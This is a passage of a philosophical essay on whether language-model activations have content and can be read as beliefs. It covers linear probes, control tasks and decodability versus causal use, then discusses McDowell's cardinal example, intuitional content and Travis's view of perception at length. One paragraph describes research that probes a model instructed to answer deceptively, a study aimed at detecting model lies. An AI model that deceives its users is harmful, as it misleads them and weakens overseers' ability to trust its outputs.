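# Whether the Internal States of AI Systems Have Content and Can Be Read as Beliefs

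## What content, belief and probes are

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, are artificial neural networks. They perform long chains of arithmetic, with settings learned from text rather than written by a programmer. When a model processes a sentence, it produces many intermediate numbers before its output. Since about 2015, researchers have trained small classifiers, called probes, to predict things from those numbers, at first grammatical properties such as part of speech and more recently whether a statement is true. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, count probes among the most widely used tools for analysing neural networks. People who use probes often describe what a probe decodes as what the model "believes" or "knows".

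Whether that description is right depends partly on experiments and partly on what belief is, which philosophers disputed long before language models existed. The answer has some practical importance. Chalmers (2025) points out in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* that a system that believes an earthquake has occurred is very different from one that has an earthquake as its goal, and someone worried about safety needs to know which they have.

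Suppose a model processes a news report from which it follows that a certain bridge is closed. Suppose also that a probe can tell, from the model's activations (the lists of numbers that its layers produce for a given input), whether a report describes the bridge as closed or open. It is tempting to conclude that the model believes the bridge is closed. Three questions stand in the way:

- Does the activation carry information about the bridge, in the sense that it varies reliably with whether the bridge is closed?
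- Does the activation have a content that can be true or false? That is, does it present the bridge as closed, so that it would be wrong if the bridge were open?
- Does the activation play the part of a belief, as opposed to a supposition or a wish?

A state can carry information without having content, and it can have content without being a belief. Egan, in *How to Think about Mental Content*, gives the usual examples of information without the possibility of error. Tree rings carry information about the tree's age, and smoke about fire, but neither can misrepresent anything. If someone counts the rings and gets the age wrong, the mistake is that person's. Fears, for example, have content without being beliefs. A driver who is afraid that the bridge is closed is in a state with the content that the bridge is closed, but may not believe that it is.

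### Vehicles, concepts and propositions

Philosophers distinguish a content from its vehicle, the physical or computational state that carries it. Egan illustrates the difference with an adding device that goes into one physical state and then a second, which together cause it to go into a third. We can map the states to numbers so that the third state always corresponds to the sum of the other two. The numbers are the contents, and the physical states are the vehicles, among which all the causal interactions take place.

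In a neural network the vehicle would be an activation, or some direction or pattern within one. It has properties that its content lacks, such as a length and a place in layer 14. Different vehicles can share a content, as the English sentence "snow is white" and its German translation do. The distinction between vehicle and content is easy to lose in the technical literature because engineers use "representation" loosely for any activation pattern that correlates with a feature of the input, as Millière and Buckner (2026) observe in *The Philosophy of Language Models*. That usage assumes, without argument, that the pattern has content. Egan remarks that mappings are easy to find, and most theorists also require the right causes, the right effects, or a function that evolution or training gave the state before they grant that it is about anything.

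Contents also differ in whether they can be true or false. The word "bridge" stands for a kind of thing and is neither true nor false on its own. The sentence "The bridge is closed" expresses a proposition, which can be true or false and can be stated in a "that" clause ("that the bridge is closed"). A feature that responds to bridges may have only the kind of content that the word "bridge" has. That content can still be wrong in a sense, since "bridge" is false of an aqueduct, but only when something applies it to the aqueduct.

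Chalmers uses this difference to distinguish two kinds of interpretability. Conceptual interpretability tries to find which concepts a system is using (such as Golden Gate Bridge), and propositional interpretability tries to find its attitudes to whole propositions (such as that the Golden Gate Bridge is large). Chalmers argues that finding the concepts is not enough, because *kill* and *humans* could be active both in a system that represents "Kill humans" and in one that represents "Don't kill humans". Chalmers is also willing to count some representations that aren't sentence-like as "generalized" propositional attitudes, such as a mouse's map-like representation of where things are, which can be accurate or inaccurate.

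### Three accounts of belief

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Belief* (2006) describes belief as the attitude we have when we take something to be the case. A person can have other attitudes to the same proposition, such as hoping, doubting or supposing that a bridge is closed. Belief also comes in degrees. A credence is a degree of belief expressed as a probability, so someone with a credence of 0.25 in rain today thinks the chance is one in four. Most beliefs are inactive most of the time. Chalmers suggests that in a neural network, inactive beliefs would be stored in the weights, the settings fixed by training, while active judgments would show up in the activations. If so, a probe trained on activations can at most find active beliefs.

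The Encyclopedia reports that most contemporary philosophers of mind accept the representational account of belief in outline. On this account, to believe that the bridge is closed is to have a stored state that has that content and plays the right role. The state has to be available for inference (the bridge is closed, so the bus will be late) and for planning (so take the ferry). Philosophers sometimes say, metaphorically, that such a representation is in the "belief box". Representationalists disagree about the form of the stored states, which some take to be like sentences and others like maps. Probing looks most promising on this account, because beliefs are internal states that a probe might find. But finding a state with the right content would not show that the state plays the right role.

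Dispositionalists start from what the believer does and would do. Someone believes that the bridge is closed if they would say so when asked, would be surprised to see traffic on it, and would go another way. The Encyclopedia gives the example of Rudolfo, an alien of unknown construction who becomes a tax lawyer and football fan and behaves exactly like a human being. It seems natural to credit Rudolfo with beliefs about tax deadlines without looking inside his head. An old objection is that no belief is tied to a fixed pattern of behaviour. For example, a person who believes it will rain takes an umbrella only if they also want to stay dry. Many dispositionalists have responded by including other mental states in their accounts, along with private reactions such as feeling surprise or talking to oneself silently. This helps with human beings but makes machines harder to judge. According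 to *AI Wellbeing* (2025), an artificial system without conscious experience could be a borderline believer on the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel's version, but not a clear one.

According to interpretationists, a system has whatever beliefs the best interpretation of its behaviour attributes to it. Daniel Dennett distinguishes three ways of predicting a thing's behaviour: treating it as a physical object, as a designed device, or as an agent with beliefs and desires. For him, a system is a believer if the third method captures patterns that the others miss. Dennett accepts that a good enough chess computer would qualify, but a thermometer would not, because physics explains its behaviour at least as well as attributing beliefs would. Interpretationists also allow that two incompatible interpretations may fit equally well, in which case there is no fact about which belief the system has. Probes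 provide only supporting evidence on this view. *AI Wellbeing* concludes that language agents, programs that combine a language model with stores of memories and plans, already have beliefs according to interpretationist theories and those dispositional theories that look only at behaviour.

So the same probe result can be nearly decisive for one philosopher and almost irrelevant to another. Saying that models have "world models" and "probabilities" instead of beliefs and credences seems to me to shift the disagreement without resolving it, though Chalmers thinks these words are useful because they don't imply a mind.

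Knowledge is usually thought to be more demanding than belief. *The Analysis of Knowledge* (2001), an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, sets out the traditional analysis, on which a person knows a proposition if it is true, they believe it, and they are justified in believing it. The justification condition is meant to exclude lucky guesses, such as when someone is confident for no reason that a coin will land tails and it does. Few epistemologists now think these three conditions are enough. Around 770, the Indian philosopher Dharmottara described travellers who mistake a mirage for water and, on reaching the spot, find real water under a rock. Their belief that there was water there was true and reasonable, but it was not knowledge.

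A few philosophers doubt that knowledge requires belief. Colin Radford describes a man who thinks he is guessing in a history quiz but gets most of the answers right, because he once learned them and never forgot. Radford holds that the man knows when Queen Elizabeth died without believing it. Critics reply that he has a tacit belief, or that he does not know. Some philosophers also recognise a lightweight sense of "know" that requires only true belief, as when a teacher asks how many pupils know the capital of Austria. When engineers say that a model "knows" something, they often probably mean no more than this, and may mean less, since they often leave open whether the model believes anything.

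### From text to activations

A language model first splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers that in current models is usually thousands of entries long. The initial vector for "bridge" is the same whether the text is about rivers or dentistry. The model then passes the vectors through a stack of layers that revise them based on the surrounding text.

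Nearly all current language models are transformers, and in a standard transformer each layer makes two additions to every vector. The attention part computes a weighted mix of information from the tokens so far, with more weight on those that matter more in context. This is how a pronoun's vector can pick up information about the noun it refers to. Then a small network called a multi-layer perceptron (MLP) transforms each vector separately. Leaving out some rescaling, Barez and colleagues write the step like this, where h is the vector before the layer:

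h′ = h + attention(h)

h_new = h′ + MLP(h′)

Each layer adds its output to a running total, called the residual stream, which later layers read. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final token into a probability for every token that might come next. Given "The bridge is closed, so we took the", a good model should put a fair amount of probability on "ferry". Researchers often probe this final position because, as *Causal Tongue-Tie* (2026) explains, attention has given it access to every earlier token and the model's next word comes from it. A probe can read the vector at this position several layers before the last, without altering the model.

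### How a linear probe works

To build a probe, a researcher collects inputs and labels them, say 1 for reports in which the bridge is closed and 0 for the rest. The researcher runs the model on each input and saves the activation vector at a chosen layer and token. The researcher then fits the probe to predict the labels from these vectors and scores it on examples that were not used in the fitting.

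The simplest common version is linear:

p = sigmoid(w·h + b)

Here h is the activation and w is a list of weights, one for each entry of h. The product w·h multiplies matching entries and adds the results, and b is a constant that shifts the total. The sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e^(−z)), converts any number z to a number between 0 and 1. Fitting the probe means adjusting w and b until p is close to the labels.

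Suppose an activation has only two entries, h = (2, 1), and a fitted probe has w = (1.2, −0.8) and b = −0.5. Then w·h = 1.2 × 2 − 0.8 × 1 = 1.6. Adding b gives 1.1, and p = sigmoid(1.1) is about 0.75, so the probe classifies the input as "closed". For the activation (1, 2), the total is −0.9 and p is about 0.29. The vector w is a direction in the space of activations, and the probe measures how far along that direction an activation lies.

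The 0.75 is the probe's estimate of the probability that this activation belongs with the examples a researcher labelled 1, not the model's credence that the bridge is closed. The calculation would look the same whether the model was quite certain or had no view.

### What successful decoding leaves open

A probe's high score shows that the label can be recovered from the activations, but not that the network uses the information. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, attributes this gap to the procedure, since the probe is trained separately on saved activations and the model's own task plays no part in that training. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) tested this by training models on tasks that did or did not require a property such as verb tense. Probes for the property scored about as well either way.

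Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026), in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, studied a case simple enough that the right answer was known in advance. They trained small transformers on sequences of nested brackets, where the model has to close the most recently opened bracket first. Probes could decode how deeply nested each position was, but removing the directions the depth probe had found did not reduce accuracy on the harder versions of the task. Blocking the single attention link from a closing bracket to its partner reduced accuracy on widely separated pairs by about 97 percentage points, while blocking a random link reduced it by about 1.4. The depth information may still play some role, since further interventions suggested that it helps to steer the attention link. The models had only two layers and were far smaller than a chatbot.

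Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) report a similar result at a more realistic scale in *Decodability is Not Causality*. They studied a truth probe on Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, a nine-billion-parameter model, which they had instructed to answer deceptively. They broke the activations down into thousands of component features and compared the features the probe weighted most with those to which the model's "True" or "False" answer was most sensitive. Only about 12% overlapped. Removing features on both lists flipped up to 27% of the answers, while removing the same number of features found only on the probe's list flipped about 6%.

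A probe can decode the right answer from a model that gives a wrong one. *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) trained a probe only on trials where a model had picked the wrong candidate, and the probe recovered the correct one 74% of the time, about 37 times the chance rate. A state can also affect a model's output when probes can barely decode it. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) studied image models that count objects and found middle-layer states like this that influenced the count, so a low probe score is poor evidence that a state has no effect on the output.

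The other worry is that a probe with enough capacity and labelled examples can learn a task on its own, using the activations for little more than telling inputs apart. For example, the activation for "bridge" nearly always reveals that the word is "bridge", so a probe for grammatical category can do very well by memorising which words are nouns. *Beyond Decodability* (2026) warns that such a score may reflect the model's encoding of word identity rather than grammar.

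Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, devised a way to measure how much this happens. The real task was to label each word with one of 45 parts of speech. For the control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random but fixed tag, so "bridge" might be tagged as a number wherever it appeared. No language model can have learned these tags from text, so a probe can get them right only by memorising them word by word. Their measure, selectivity, is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. Their results for the first layer of ELMo, a language model from 2018, were as follows.

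| Probe | Real task (%) | Control task (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| MLP, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| MLP, 10 hidden units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The three probes score almost the same on the real task. The control shows that the large MLP could have reached its score mostly by memorising, and that even the linear probe memorises a good deal. The control can also change a conclusion about the network. Linear probes did slightly better on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2 against 96.6) but were more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0), so the first layer may have scored higher because word identity is easier to read there.

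*Probing via Prompting* (2022) criticizes control tasks for assuming that a probe's success on random tags is due to the probe alone. If it were, the probe should learn the tags equally well from any representations. But representations that make words easy to tell apart also make the control task easier, so a high control score may partly be due to the network.

A different limitation matters more for claims about belief, because truth is a property of sentences. Belinkov notes that the method suits properties of words and that it is unclear how to extend it to properties of sentences. "Bridge" occurs many times, so a probe can memorise its random tag in training and reproduce it in the test. A sentence that occurs only once can't appear in both training and test, so the control score would be at chance however much the probe had relied on shortcuts.

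Researchers can get around this by building the control from the shortcut they suspect. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) used such controls for probes on a model's states as it writes out its reasoning. The probes predicted which states would recover a correct answer when patched into another run. Early states recovered it more often than late ones, so a probe could score well just by detecting position. One control therefore gave all the states at a position the same random label, and another shuffled the real labels among states at the same position. All 50 main probes beat the shuffled control. A truth probe would need the same kind of control for each shortcut it could use, such as the topic of a sentence or the presence of "not", and researchers can only build these controls for shortcuts they have thought of.

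## Thought experiments about recognition: McDowell's cardinal

In *Mind and World* (1994), the philosopher John McDowell defended a version of the view that visual experience already has the propositional content of the judgments we base on it. On this view, when someone looks up and sees that a bridge is closed, her experience has the content that the bridge is closed, and in judging that it is closed she simply accepts that content. McDowell gave up part of his view fourteen years later because of an example about a bird. He uses the example to argue that a person can know a fact by recognising something, without first having an experience whose content includes that fact. If he is right, there may be no earlier state with that content for introspection or a probe to find.

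### The Myth of the Given

Suppose you ask a birdwatcher why she thinks there are cardinals in the area, and she says that she saw one on the fence. She has given a reason for her belief. The light that reached her eyes also helps to explain the belief, but only as a cause, as water helps to explain rust, and not as a justification. Wilfrid Sellars, who set the terms of this discussion in 1956, called the domain of justifying, and being able to justify, what one says the "space of reasons". An experience is something that happens to a person, so it is not obvious how it can belong to that space.

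One answer, which Sellars called the Myth of the Given, is that the senses deliver raw input before the perceiver applies any concepts to it, and that this input ultimately grounds her judgements. Gersel and Thybo Jensen (2018), in their *Introduction* to a collection of papers on experience, describe the Myth as extending the space of reasons to things unsuited to being reasons. In McDowell's view, the mistake is to suppose that anything can give a person a reason without drawing on her conceptual capacities, the capacities of reason that she uses when she judges. He does not object to saying that perception gives us things to know.

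Denying that experience gives us reasons also creates a problem. Donald Davidson held that only a belief can justify another belief, so experience causes beliefs but doesn't justify them. McDowell objects that our beliefs might then support one another, but nothing outside them would count for or against them, and it would be hard to see how they were about the world at all. He proposes that experience is passive but that conceptual capacities already operate in it. Nobody decides to see a red cube as red, but the capacity that operates when a person sees it that way is one she could also use to judge that it is red.

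Why should experience need conceptual content in order to supply reasons? Gersel, Thybo Jensen and Thaning (2017), in *McDowell's New Conceptualism and the Difference between Chickens, Colours and Cardinals*, reconstruct the argument of *Mind and World* roughly as follows:

1. If something is a person's reason for a judgement, she must be able to examine it and ask whether it is good enough.
2. To do that, she has to compare it with the judgement and ask whether it implies the judgement or makes it likely.
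3. She can make the comparison only if she grasps both sides in terms she can think with, which means in concepts.

They call this the Comparison Model of justification. It excludes reasons whose connection to the belief the person doesn't recognize. If someone's knee ached whenever a storm was coming, but she had no idea of the connection, the ache would not be her reason for expecting a storm, however reliable it was. McDowell made a similar point against Christopher Peacocke, who holds that experiences represent the world non-conceptually. On Peacocke's theory, the accuracy of an experience can guarantee the truth of a judgement. But Peacocke states the content of experience in a theoretical vocabulary that ordinary perceivers don't have, so McDowell thinks they can't appreciate the guarantee.

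The argument does not require anyone to make an inference. A person who sees that there is a red cube in front of her can cite this as her reason for believing that there is one. Her reason implies her belief, but she did not first learn that she was seeing a red cube and then infer that one was there.

### Two people and one bird

In *Avoiding the Myth of the Given* (2008), McDowell keeps the claim that experience has conceptual content but gives up two assumptions he used to make about it:

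- that the content of experience is propositional, like the content of a judgement;
- that the content of an experience includes everything the experience enables its subject to know without inference.

McDowell uses the example of a cardinal, a North American songbird whose male is bright red with a black mask, to challenge the second assumption. In his version the observers are himself and another person, but the example is easier to follow with a birdwatcher and a friend standing next to her.

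The birdwatcher sees the bird clearly and knows, without inferring it, that it is a cardinal. Someone comparing the bird with a photograph in a field guide infers what it is from how it looks, but the birdwatcher can recognise cardinals on sight if viewing conditions are good enough. On the old assumption, it follows that the concept *cardinal* is part of the content of her experience.

The friend has the same view of the bird but can't tell what it is, and he may not even have the concept of a cardinal. If he doesn't, the concept can't figure in the content of his experience, because McDowell holds that only capacities a person has can operate in that person's experience. Yet his experience might make the bird visually present just as hers does, with the same red, the same outline and the same hop along the fence. If it can do so without involving the concept *cardinal*, there seems to be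 no reason to insist that her experience involves it.

McDowell accepts that the bird looks like a cardinal to her and not to him. On his account, this means only that her experience inclines her to say that it is a cardinal and his does not. The bird can still be present to them in the same way, even though they differ in what they are ready to judge.

On the new account, the experience makes the bird visually present to the birdwatcher, and her ability to recognize cardinals by sight enables her to know what it is. McDowell thinks the content of the experience need not include the concept *cardinal*, or even the concept *bird*.

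Her judgement that what she sees is a cardinal has ordinary propositional content. It would be false if she were looking at a painted decoy, and she could not make it without the concept of a cardinal. Her knowledge therefore has content, and she can put it into words. But that content goes beyond the content of the experience that enabled her to know it, so something other than the experience's content has to entitle her to the extra part.

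McDowell's conclusion is also modest, since he says only that we need not suppose that the concept figures in her experience, not that it never does. And he relies on a judgement about what seeing the bird is like, which some people may not share. Nagase (2026) argues in *The Intimate Harmony between the Intellect and Sensibility* that theoretical knowledge can reshape the way a person's perception is organised. If so, a practised birdwatcher may well pick out the mask and the bill where her friend notices only something red. McDowell could accept this, since he needs only a possible pair of observers who see the bird alike, though actual birdwatchers and novices may see it differently.

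Gersel and colleagues argue that the example undermines McDowell's original argument for conceptual content, and I think this problem is harder to answer. According to the Comparison Model, the birdwatcher should be able to compare her experience with her judgement and see that the experience supports it. But if the content of her experience covers only such things as colour and shape, it does not imply that the bird is a cardinal. It would make this likely if she added a premise about what cardinals look like, but then her knowledge would rest on an inference, and McDowell insists that it doesn't. So she must be entitled to her judgement in some other way, which might also work for "that is red" and "that is a cube". If it does, the argument in *Mind and World* gives us no reason to think that experience has conceptual content at all. Gersel and colleagues conclude that McDowell needs a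 new argument for conceptual content, not that experience has none.

### "This cube" and "this is a cube"

If the concepts *cardinal* and *bird* need not figure in the experience, others still do. McDowell suggests that it is natural to include only concepts of what philosophers since Aristotle have called the proper and common sensibles. The proper sensibles of sight are the properties that only sight detects, such as colour. Common sensibles are those that more than one sense can detect, such as shape, size, position and movement.

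McDowell could have dropped just one of the two assumptions, which Gersel and colleagues note are independent, and still said that the birdwatcher's experience has a modest propositional content, perhaps that there is something small and red on the fence. He drops both because he has come to agree with the philosopher Charles Travis on one point: if experiences had propositional content, it would be hard to deny that having an experience is already taking things to be so. But things can look a certain way to someone who doesn't take them to be that way. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two lines of equal length look unequal because of the arrowheads at their ends, and they go on looking unequal to someone who has measured them and knows they are equal. McDowell wants experience to *entitle* us to take things to be so.

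McDowell's replacement is intuitional content. "Intuition" here is Kant's term for having an object in view. Intuitional content is more like the phrase "this cube", which presents an object as a cube without making a claim about it, than like the sentence "This is a cube", which is true or false. Spathis, in a thesis on McDowell and Travis, illustrates the same contrast with "this red table" and "This table is red".

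Such content is unified, even though it is not a statement. The birdwatcher sees one thing that is red, has a certain shape and is moving; she does not receive the redness, shape and movement separately and then assemble them. McDowell credits this unity to the understanding, and follows Kant in holding that the same function unifies judgements and intuitions. When we judge, we put the elements together ourselves, whereas in experience we find them already together.

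The comparison with phrases like "this cube" is only approximate. Sellars took it more literally, holding that perception supplies fragments of thought that need completing, as "this cube" needs something like "is a die". Matthews (2019), in *Recognition and Judgment*, explains that McDowell rejects this because having a red cube in view can be complete in itself. For McDowell, its content is conceptual because every aspect of it is in a form suitable for use in a judgement, whether or not the person has used it in one.

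McDowell also thinks that the form of an intuition depends on the kind of object in view. The friend can know that he sees an animal without exercising any special recognitional capacity. McDowell tentatively suggests that "animal" describes how the content of the friend's experience is unified and is not a further item in that content. Experiences with this form can present a thing as perching or hopping, which experiences of stones cannot.

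On this account, experience makes knowledge available in two ways. The birdwatcher can make explicit some aspect of what her experience already contains, as when she judges that the thing on the fence is red. McDowell describes this as carving a piece of content out of the intuition. She may first need to find an expression for that content, such as "that shade" if she has no word for the exact shade. The shade was already part of the content of her experience. Alternatively, she can use a recognitional capacity to judge that the bird is a cardinal, which was not part of the content. In both cases she makes a propositional judgement without inferring it.

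### Could recognition do all the work?

If the birdwatcher's experience can put the bird in view and leave her recognitional capacity to supply *cardinal*, perhaps recognition could supply *red* and *round* too. Experience would then have no content, intuitional or otherwise. Travis had in effect reached this conclusion before McDowell wrote about the cardinal. In *The Silence of the Senses*, Travis (2004) argues that nothing in a perceptual experience represents anything to the perceiver as so. Perception only puts our surroundings in view, and we represent things as so when we judge them to be so.

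McDowell describes a view of this sort in a 2013 paper, quoted at length in *The middle sections of McDowell's 'Perceptual Experience'* (2014). On this account, a person has things in view and then uses additional capacities to bring them under concepts. If she comes to know something, the quality of those additional capacities warrants her belief, and her experience warrants nothing. The birdwatcher judges that the bird is red in the same way she judges that it is a cardinal.

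The cardinal case shows at most that someone can see a cardinal without the concept *cardinal*, and it does not follow that anyone can see one without any concepts. Matthews quotes a similar point that Connolly makes about apples. A person who doesn't know what an apple is might still see one as a round, red object. When she learns what apples are, she would then be replacing one conceptual state with another, and her experience need never have been free of concepts.

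Travis has independent arguments, though. One starts from the premise that if experience represented things as being a certain way, the perceiver should be able to tell which way from how things look. According to Spathis, Travis then distinguishes two kinds of look. A *visual look* depends on the visual effect a thing has under given conditions, such as from a certain angle. A red apple has the visual look of an apple, but also of a wax apple and a well-painted wooden one. The look does not determine which of these has to be there for things to be the way they look, so it does not fix a content. A *thinkable look* depends on what the evidence suggests. When post piles up on a doorstep, it looks as if the residents are away. This look does fix a content, but it is the content of a conclusion that someone draws or is ready to draw, and having it is a matter of thinking rather than seeing.

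Travis calls it cheating to say that for things to look a certain way just *is* for experience to represent them as being that way, because looks were supposed to explain how a perceiver recognises what her experience represents. According to *On McDowell's response to Travis' 'The silence of the senses'* (2017), McDowell disputed this passage in a lecture in Dublin in 2013. Matthews thinks that Travis's argument begs the question, because it allows only for looks that involve no concepts and looks that already express a judgement, whereas conceptualists believe in something between the two. The Müller-Lyer lines seem to be an example of this middle kind. They look unequal in length, which is a fairly definite way for lines to look, even to people who firmly judge that they are equal.

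Travis's other argument concerns generality. The concept *cardinal* applies to any number of birds, while the bird on the fence is one particular thing. Travis thinks the senses can only present us with particulars, so anyone who puts concepts into experience confuses the things we see with the concepts they fall under. Matthews replies that a conceptualist can agree that the birdwatcher sees a bird and not a concept, since the concept is involved in how she sees the bird.

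### Whether Travis falls for the Myth

McDowell's main reply is that Travis has revived the Myth of the Given. If having the bird in view involves none of the birdwatcher's conceptual capacities, it is the kind of raw input that cannot give her a reason. On Travis's view, she uses her concepts only when she judges, so they cannot help explain why the judgement was reasonable.

Travis suspects that this way of thinking would cut thought off from the world, since birds and fences are not conceptual. In *Travis on Frege, Kant, and the Given*, McDowell denies this and says he does not require thoughts to have the same form as the things they are about. He claims that things bear on a person's reason only through her conceptual capacities. She can still take in a bird, but only by using those capacities.

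Gersel and Thybo Jensen report that Travis's response has changed over time. He used to accept that there was a myth to avoid, and argued that he had avoided it. More recently he has said that he does not find McDowell's account of the Myth compelling, and he has looked for false premises that might have led McDowell to it. In *A Worldly Bearing*, he suggests that, apart from any direct reasons, McDowell has a motive for thinking that appearances represent things as so, namely that experience could not otherwise bear rationally on thought. Travis agrees that experience must bear rationally on thought, but denies that it has to represent anything to do so. According to the commentary on McDowell's 2013 paper, Travis holds that reason can properly connect something conceptual with something that isn't, as it does when the birdwatcher recognises a particular bird as a cardinal.

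An argument from error might also push people towards Travis. Someone who sees a red rectangle and someone who suffers a perfect illusion of one can have experiences with the same content. If an experience got its authority from its content, the person who really sees the rectangle might seem no better placed than the other. We would then have to say either that experience never puts us in touch with the rectangle itself or that its authority has nothing to do with content. In the 2013 paper McDowell rejects both options. He says that two experiences can share a content but have it in different ways, and that one of them has it by making a rectangle present to the perceiver. Our ability to see such things is fallible, but that does not show that it gives us less than the rectangle itself when it works. This reply removes a possible reason for accepting Travis's view, though probably not Travis's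 own reason, and it is not an argument against the view.

Much of the disagreement seems to me to depend on a distinction that Gersel and Thybo Jensen draw between two ways of providing something. Milk provides nutrition by being nutritious, and a milkman provides it by delivering the milk. They read McDowell as treating experience like the milk, so that the experience itself is the perceiver's reason, although they acknowledge that this reading is controversial. If experience is more like the milkman, it could supply a reason, such as a fact about the bird or a belief about it, without having the conceptual content that McDowell thinks reasons must have. They find it hard to say which view Travis holds. But a defender of silent senses could take the milkman view, and McDowell would then have to show that experience must be a reason and not just supply one.

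The cardinal example makes this harder for McDowell, because he already allows that the birdwatcher can know that the bird is a cardinal even when the content of her experience includes nothing about cardinals as such. He can still say that her recognitional capacity needs some conceptual content to work on, and that Travis's account gives it none. But if Gersel and colleagues are right, he has not explained what that content contributes to her entitlement.

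### The dilemma about revision

A 2024 paper, *Intuitional Content or Avoiding the Myth of the Given*, argues that intuitional content is itself a form of the Myth. On McDowell's account, the birdwatcher and her friend share this content despite their different knowledge, and it is the starting point for anything else either can learn from the experience. This suggests that it is stable, both between people and over time. But according to Sellars, empirical thinking is rational because it can correct itself. Any part of it can be challenged, though not all of it at once. So if intuitional content can be revised, it isn't stable. If it can't be, it isn't empirical and conceptual in the sense McDowell needs, and he is left with a foundation that isn't open to rational challenge, which is what Sellars objected to.

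The paper asks whether we could revise the basic concepts that divide the scene into coloured, shaped objects, even when we see those objects perfectly well. McDowell can say that people correct their perceptions, for example when they discover that the light was misleading, but the paper replies that this is the wrong kind of revision. Everyday life offers some evidence that perception does not follow revisions of the relevant kind. A child who has learned the word "fish" will apply it to a dolphin, and will later learn to say that a dolphin is a mammal. According to the paper, this changes what she says but not what she sees.

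McDowell's earlier work contains some hints that intuitional content could change slowly, along with the language that a community passes on to its children. The paper counts this as choosing one side of the dilemma, because the content would then vary with one's language and period in history. It instead proposes, drawing on Kant, that our first sorting of things by their visible form is not conceptual at all. On this view, we take responsibility for the results by treating them as hypotheses and testing them, and this brings them into the space of reasons.

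I doubt that McDowell has to accept the starting point. The cardinal case requires only that two people see a bird alike on one occasion, not that some layer of experience is the same for everybody at all times. The paper attributes belief in such a layer to McDowell more by inference than from what he says. If he doesn't believe in one, he can allow that the content is open to revision and that the birdwatcher and her friend still share it because they grew up with much the same basic concepts. He would have to give up the idea that what we most basically see never changes, but it isn't clear that he wanted to hold it.

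### Putting recognition back into experience

Other critics think McDowell should not have changed his mind. *Two Versions of the Conceptual Content of Experience* (2019) rejects both his retractions and prefers the view in *Mind and World*. Matthews also defends a rich account, on which a person's experience can contain whatever she can recognise. This includes, for the birdwatcher, that there is a cardinal on the fence, and might include, for an art historian, that a painting is a Morandi still life.

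Matthews argues, in part, that McDowell's thinner content is hard to pin down. If it includes colours but not species, it is unclear whether it includes ultramarine. A painter may recognise ultramarine at a glance when most people cannot, which makes it seem more like *cardinal* than like *red*. Some languages have had words only for black, white and red, but it would be odd to limit everyone's colour content to those three. The approach also seems to suit sight better than hearing. When someone hears a cough, it is difficult to say what they hear *of* the cough, unless we fall back on patterns of sound waves.

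Matthews also suspects that calling intuitional content "conceptual" is only labelling. In *Mind and World*, McDowell himself warned against attaching the word to content that one otherwise describes just as one's opponents do. And if the content isn't propositional, it doesn't entail anything, so it is unclear how it supports a judgement. Nagase partly defends McDowell by looking at the capacities involved instead of the format of the content. For Nagase, a capacity is conceptual if its owner can improve it by using connections among the features of the situations in which she exercises it. A chess player does this when she learns to notice that a knight's move is a mistake because of where the queen stands, and Nagase argues that people can train their perception in much the same way. This account gives the word "conceptual" some substance, and it makes being conceptual a matter of degree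 and not specific to human beings. But it explains more about how perception belongs to a rational life than about how a particular experience supports a particular judgement.

The central disagreement is about whether recognising is already judging. Suppose the birdwatcher knows that her neighbour puts decoys around the neighbourhood. She seems to recognise a cardinal at the end of the garden, but waits to see whether it flies off before making up her mind. Matthews concludes that recognition is part of experience and comes before judgement, even if only logically and not in time. As Matthews reads McDowell's later view, recognising a cardinal just is judging that it is one. The bird would then produce the judgement in her, and she would never have been free to believe otherwise.

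That last step doesn't seem to follow. McDowell says that the birdwatcher's experience *inclines* her to say that the bird is a cardinal, and she can resist an inclination, as she does when she waits. Matthews could answer that an inclination is not a reason, and that the birdwatcher needs something with the content that there is a cardinal there in order to weigh it and decide whether to accept it.

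The friend's experience does not settle the matter either, because on the rich account the birdwatcher's experience also contains the colours and shapes that her friend sees. The two experiences can therefore have much in common without being the same. Both accounts can describe what the two people see, what they say and how the birdwatcher hesitates over a possible decoy. They differ over whether she is already in a perceptual state with the content that there is a cardinal in the garden when she hesitates. Matthews thinks that she is, while McDowell has thought since 2008 that she need not be.

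## When reliable recognition amounts to knowledge

If McDowell is right, the birdwatcher knows that the bird is a cardinal, even though her friend, who can't identify it, may have an experience with the same content. Something other than that content must make her response knowledge, and it is not obvious what.

A 2008 blog post, *a puzzle about McDowell's most recent position*, states the worry using a distinction from *Mind and World* between justifying someone and merely excusing them. If somebody jogs your elbow and you spill your wine, the jog excuses you, but it was not your reason for spilling the wine. McDowell now says that the experience inclines the birdwatcher to judge that the bird is a cardinal. The post objects that this makes the experience a cause of her judgement, like the jog, and not a reason for it. The same objection would apply to much of what people notice at a glance,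 such as that the bird above the door is a raven and not a crow. Even perching, which McDowell allows into the content of experience, is hard to recognise without knowing a fair amount about how such an animal moves.

### Chicks, particles and birds

DeVries and Coates explain that Sellars had two requirements for observational knowledge. What the speaker says has to be a reliable symptom of the state of affairs it reports, and the speaker has to know that it is. A parrot trained to squawk "That's red" at red things and nothing else would be reliable, but it would not know that it was reliable, or even what "red" means.

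Chicken-sexers, who sort newly hatched chicks into males and females, are a harder case. In the philosophers' version, the expert sorts chicks correctly but has no sensory awareness of the features he is responding to. Gersel and colleagues present this as an assumption, and real experts may not be like this. The expert looks at a chick and finds himself inclined to say "male". Unlike the parrot, he understands what he is saying. But if nobody has ever told him how well he does, he seems to have only a hunch.

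Suppose he then learns that his hunches are nearly always right. He can now reason that he is inclined to call this chick male, that his inclinations about chicks are reliable, and that the chick is therefore very probably male. This is a good argument, but it starts from a fact about himself, and he is using his inclination much like a gauge reading. With practice he may stop going through the steps, but he would still need them to defend his judgment if asked.

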